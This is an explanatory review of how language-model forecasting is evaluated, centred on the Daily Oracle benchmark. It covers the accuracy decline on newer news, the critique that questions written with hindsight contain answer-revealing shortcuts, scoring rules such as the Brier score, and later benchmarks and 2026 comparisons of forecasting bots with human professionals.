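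Most models still did worse on newer articles than on older ones, which is surprising because each article contains the answer. Dai and colleagues conclude that the overall decline has two causes. Models lack knowledge of recent events, which retrieval can partly supply, and their "representations" are outdated, meaning that their internal picture of language and the world no longer fits new text. If this is right, developers need to keep training their models on new text as well as giving them a search tool.

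### Competing explanations for the decline

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that models handle newer text less well. Thomas, Block and Goldblum trained small models on web text from one year at a time, tested them on text from other years, and compared each with a model trained on text from the test year. The disadvantage grew with the number of years between the training and test text, and it was larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. But each model was trained on only one year of text, and predicting words is a different task from finding an answer in an article.

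The further training that Öncel and colleagues gave six models is closer to a direct test. The models answered Daily Oracle questions without the articles and were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. The average gain was 0.043 on questions from after the original cutoff and 0.027 on questions from before it. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't come from learning about recent events. They think the new training data helped on older questions because it included many older pages.

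On their own questions about pages published after the new training data ended, the average gain was 0.028. The models can't have memorised those outcomes. They may have acquired more up-to-date knowledge of the world, which would fit Dai and colleagues' explanation, or they may have got better at answering questions of this kind.

A simpler explanation for the decline in the source-article setting is that models remember facts from training. Given a November 2020 article about the American presidential election, a model can answer from memory who won, even if it misreads the article. With an article from after its cutoff, it has to rely on the text. Accuracy would then be higher on older articles even if the model read both equally well. Changing the facts in old articles, so that memory gives the wrong answer, could separate the two explanations.

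The questions may also have changed over the years. In the set that Öncel and colleagues used, the share of "yes" answers fell from 53.4% to about 50% after 2023. That alone would lower the accuracy of a model that tends to answer "yes", though by no more than three or four points, and it can't affect multiple-choice questions. Other changes in difficulty are harder to measure. Wording also matters, since a small classifier trained on the dataset can pick out many correct answers from the text of the questions and options alone.

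Other studies show how much a trend can depend on the questions. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about news from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later years. The same two models did worse on later years in a task about which scientific papers cite each other. *Test of Time* (2025) compared two kinds of questions about the same scientific papers. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions mostly fell after the models' cutoffs, while accuracy on questions written by a language model did not.

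The decline also appears outside Daily Oracle. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that newer models lost accuracy from month to month on questions made from news between May and August 2025.

The models' own cutoffs don't easily explain when their accuracy began to fall. The eight models' average accuracy on multiple choice questions was 57.6% in 2020 and 58.6% in 2021, then fell to 54.4% in 2022 and 50.2% in 2023. Dai and colleagues place the turning point around September 2021 for all the models, including those with cutoffs in 2023 and 2024. They hypothesize that training collections contain far more text from before that date than from after it. They add that many websites began to block the programs that collect training data after ChatGPT appeared, but that was in late 2022, too late to explain a turn in 2021.

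GPT-3.5 filtered the questions, and its knowledge cutoff is also September 2021, so it may have let through a different mix of questions from that date on. Filtering the same questions again with a newer model would show whether the turning point moves.

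## Whether the questions test forecasting

A fall in accuracy is evidence about forecasting only if the questions require forecasting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka, Shashwat Goel, Jonas Geiping and Florian Tramèr doubt that most of Daily Oracle's questions require it. The paper came out in 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2026.

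### Questions written with hindsight

The critique starts with a problem that affects backtests in general. Anyone who picks a question after the event knows the outcome, and the choice of question can reveal it. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' collection needed no forecasting for reasons like this.

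Questions made from news can reveal outcomes because journalists cover some outcomes more than others. They write about schools closing in Nevada but seldom about schools staying open in Washington, so a question based on an article is likely to be about something that happened. Journalists also stop covering some subjects. If a company shuts down early in 2025, few articles will mention it later that year, so a news-based dataset will probably not ask about its third-quarter revenue. In 2024 that would have been a reasonable question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

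Questions written afterwards can also be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One Daily Oracle question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. The answer is yes, though a sensible forecaster would have put the chance close to zero. A forecaster who knew that the question came from a news story would say yes. Another question is whether an apple juice recall will grow to exactly 133,500 cases, and the answer is again yes.

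Paleka and colleagues estimate that such questions make up over 90% of the dataset, though they call this judgment "inherently subjective" and ask for better measurements. The seven-criterion filter was unlikely to remove these questions, because none of its criteria concerns whether anyone would have thought of the question in advance.

### A small classifier with no news

The experiment by Paleka and colleagues is stronger evidence than the estimate. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to pick the correct answers to Daily Oracle questions. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news articles. For multiple-choice questions, it predicted the letter of the correct answer from the question and its four options.

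It reached up to 80% on these questions, where guessing scores 25%. The best yearly average among Dai and colleagues' eight models in the closed-book setting was 77.7%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on questions from 2021, a year its training data covered. Paleka and colleagues then rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, and better prompts, but a classifier still scored 55%.

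The 2025 version of the paper gives the 80% figure for different question formats in different places. The main text reports "over 80%" for true/false questions, while the appendix reports "up to 80%" for multiple choice. These could both be correct, because the appendix describes a classifier for each format, but it gives no separate result for true/false questions. The format matters because 80% is 55 percentage points above guessing on multiple choice but only 30 points above it on true/false.

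The same method scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold. If those were yes/no questions, as most on forecasting sites are, the classifier was five to nine points above guessing. Human-written questions therefore seem to have weaker shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that reveal the answer without any reasoning about events. The comparison is imperfect because questions with four answer options have more text that could contain patterns.

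Paleka and colleagues don't identify the patterns their classifier used, but some sample questions Dai and colleagues published suggest what they might be. One asks whether the prosecution's key witness in a New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The answer is no, and the odd phrasing suggests that the question writer started from the fact that the witness was Cohen. Another asks whether a US House committee will vote "unanimously" to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. The answer is yes, and a person who didn't know the result would be less likely to ask about unanimity.

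Multiple-choice questions have another weakness. The correct option comes from a real event, while a language model writes the wrong ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the wrong options may be less likely to happen than the correct one, which could be one reason models did much better than guessing in this format.

### Why the classifier could beat much larger models

The DeBERTa classifier learned from many Daily Oracle questions with their correct answers. It could pick up patterns in the wording, such as a kind of phrase that usually goes with "no", or a style that correct options tend to have and distractors don't. Dai and colleagues' eight models had no such training on the dataset. They had to answer from general information about the world, though their training may have covered Detroit or Congress far more thoroughly than DeBERTa's did.

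Good judgment about the world can even lower a forecaster's score on these questions. Suppose the answers to two very specific questions are "yes" and "no". A forecaster who correctly considers both events improbable will answer "no" to both and score 50%. This may partly explain why most models drifted towards 50% on true/false questions. Dai and colleagues offer the related explanation that "no" covers every outcome other than the one in the question.

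Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from real knowledge. Its training questions contained recent news, and subjects recur from month to month, so it could have learned who held an office or which team was winning. Paleka and colleagues believe it "only catches on easy shortcuts". Training another classifier on the answer options without the questions would help test their claim, because high accuracy would have to come mostly from the options.

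### Effects on scores, rankings and the trend

Pairing a "yes" question with a "no" question for each article stops a model from scoring well by always answering "yes". But the two kinds of question can still be worded differently, and Paleka and colleagues consider such counterbalancing an incomplete fix. Two of them, Paleka and Tramèr, used a similar technique in an earlier news-based dataset, which the group criticises on the same grounds.

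The two groups agree on some of the other problems. Dai and colleagues list two as limitations: news leaves out possible events that never happened, and the questions and distractors may carry the biases of an outdated question-writing model. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that these flaws inflated the reported performance of language models. They also say that the flaws might not affect rankings, which they regard as the main purpose of public benchmarks. The better forecaster still ranks first if every model benefits equally from a shortcut, but models may differ in how much they exploit shortcuts, so the rankings could also be wrong.

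Daily Oracle's main result compares each model with itself at different dates. Suppose that shortcuts let a model answer a share *s* of the questions correctly, and that its accuracy on the remaining questions is *a*. Its overall accuracy is then

$$A = s + (1-s)\,a$$

If a shortcut correctly answers 30% of the questions and the model's accuracy on the rest falls from 60% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 72% to 65%. The shortcut raises both scores and reduces the decline from ten points to seven, but it doesn't cause the decline. If accuracy on the rest instead stays at 60% while the share answered by the shortcut falls from 30% to 20%, overall accuracy falls from 72% to 68% even though the model forecasts as well as before.

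Shortcuts therefore leave the trend unaffected only if they stay equally useful over time. The question-writing model changed in October 2024, too late to explain a decline that had begun years earlier. The shortcuts could still have changed before then, for example if GPT-4 wrote differently about events it remembered from training than about newer ones. The classifier's accuracy for each year would show whether this happened, but Paleka and colleagues report only overall figures.

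Future upgrades to the question-writing model and its prompts are a greater concern. The classifier's accuracy was 25 points lower on the rebuilt questions, so a new model and new prompts can change the shortcuts substantially. Such a change would probably have less effect on large models that haven't trained on the dataset, but even an effect of a few points would matter because the measured decline is only a few points a year.

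### What accuracy leaves out

Dai and colleagues score the models only by accuracy. A model that thinks an event has a 55% chance of happening and one that thinks it has a 95% chance both answer "yes", so they get the same credit. The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes between them. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0, it is

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

If the event happens, the 55% forecast scores 0.2025 and the 95% forecast scores 0.0025. If it doesn't, they score 0.3025 and 0.9025, so the more confident forecast is penalized much more heavily for being wrong.

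Suppose three forecasters each give a single probability to every one of 100 events, and 70 of the events happen. All three would have answered "yes" every time.

| Forecast for every event | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 0.2325 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.2725 |

The 70% forecast is best because it matches how often the events happen. The overconfident forecaster did worse than someone who said 50% every time, which would score 0.25 and requires no knowledge of the events.

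Accuracy can misrepresent change over time as well. If the probability a model gives to events that happen falls from 52% to 48%, its answers go from right to wrong despite the small change, whereas a fall from 95% to 55% leaves its accuracy the same. Asking for probabilities would also let a model express uncertainty without refusing to answer, which Dai and colleagues count as a wrong answer.

Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but not as the main measure for yes/no questions. They warn that the Brier score, where lower is better, has its own bias. In a test where half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the others averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, and so appears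 better. They recommend reporting at least two other measures alongside the Brier score: the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, and calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time.

### Open-ended questions from news

Goel and Geiping later made their own forecasting questions from news, with Nikhil Chandak and two others. The questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* have no answer options. For one question, a model must name the person who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko). It has no distractors to rule out, and a random guess is almost certain to be wrong.

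Chandak and colleagues wanted questions for training a forecasting model as well as for testing it. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,321 articles. A different model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked whether each question was about the future and whether the article clearly supported a single answer, and rejected 60% of the questions. It then chose the best remaining question from each article, which left about 157,000.

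More than 40% of these contained the answer in the question, the background information or the rules for deciding the outcome, although the prompt had forbidden this. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote or rejected about 90% of the affected questions, and a simple text search removed the rest. After dropping questions with numerical answers or early dates, Chandak and colleagues had 52,183 left, or 7% of the original number. Many of the rejected questions were valid but had numerical answers or were second choices from the same article.

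They also tested whether the filtering mattered. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned shortcuts that didn't work elsewhere. Training it on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better, and training it on only 10,000 questions with all the filters applied improved it more.

For the final test, Chandak and colleagues used five outlets that had not supplied any training questions, so a model couldn't succeed by learning one newspaper's habits. They began with 1,000 questions and discarded any that another model couldn't answer with a search tool. That model also looked for the earliest date each answer was known, since newspapers sometimes report events late. After a manual check, 302 questions remained. The tested models could read news from a fixed archive, but only up to a month before the resolution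 date, whereas Dai and colleagues had allowed articles up to the day before it.

Each model gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is correct. Chandak and colleagues adapt the Brier score so that higher is better:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer with 95% confidence earns 0.9975, and a wrong one loses 0.9025. A model with no basis for an answer can give a probability of zero and score zero.

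This design deals with distractors, copied answers and false confidence, but not with the bias of news towards things that happened. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that late reporting makes some questions easier. A text search for the answer also can't detect a question too specific for anyone to have thought of in advance. And open-ended questions don't entirely replace yes/no questions, because training on them alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

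### Controlled backtests and live tests

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, limit the information a model can use to answer an old question. They include a question only if the simulated forecast date is on or after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. The model can search the web, but the search tool excludes later pages, and a second model checks the results for later information. The second model isn't given the question, so it can't filter results according to the answer. In an audit, 1.37% of the search results still contained information from after the permitted date. Ma and colleagues score the chosen answers and don't ask for probabilities, so they can't distinguish a 55% forecast from a 95% one either.

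Live tests such as ForecastBench and Prophet Arena avoid hindsight, but they have other weaknesses. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions and found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed just two templates. Models may also copy human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how models compare with people, but the figure comes from the organisation behind ForecastBench.

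### Forecasting systems and people in 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about level with expert human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

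Individual professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of people and bots. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.
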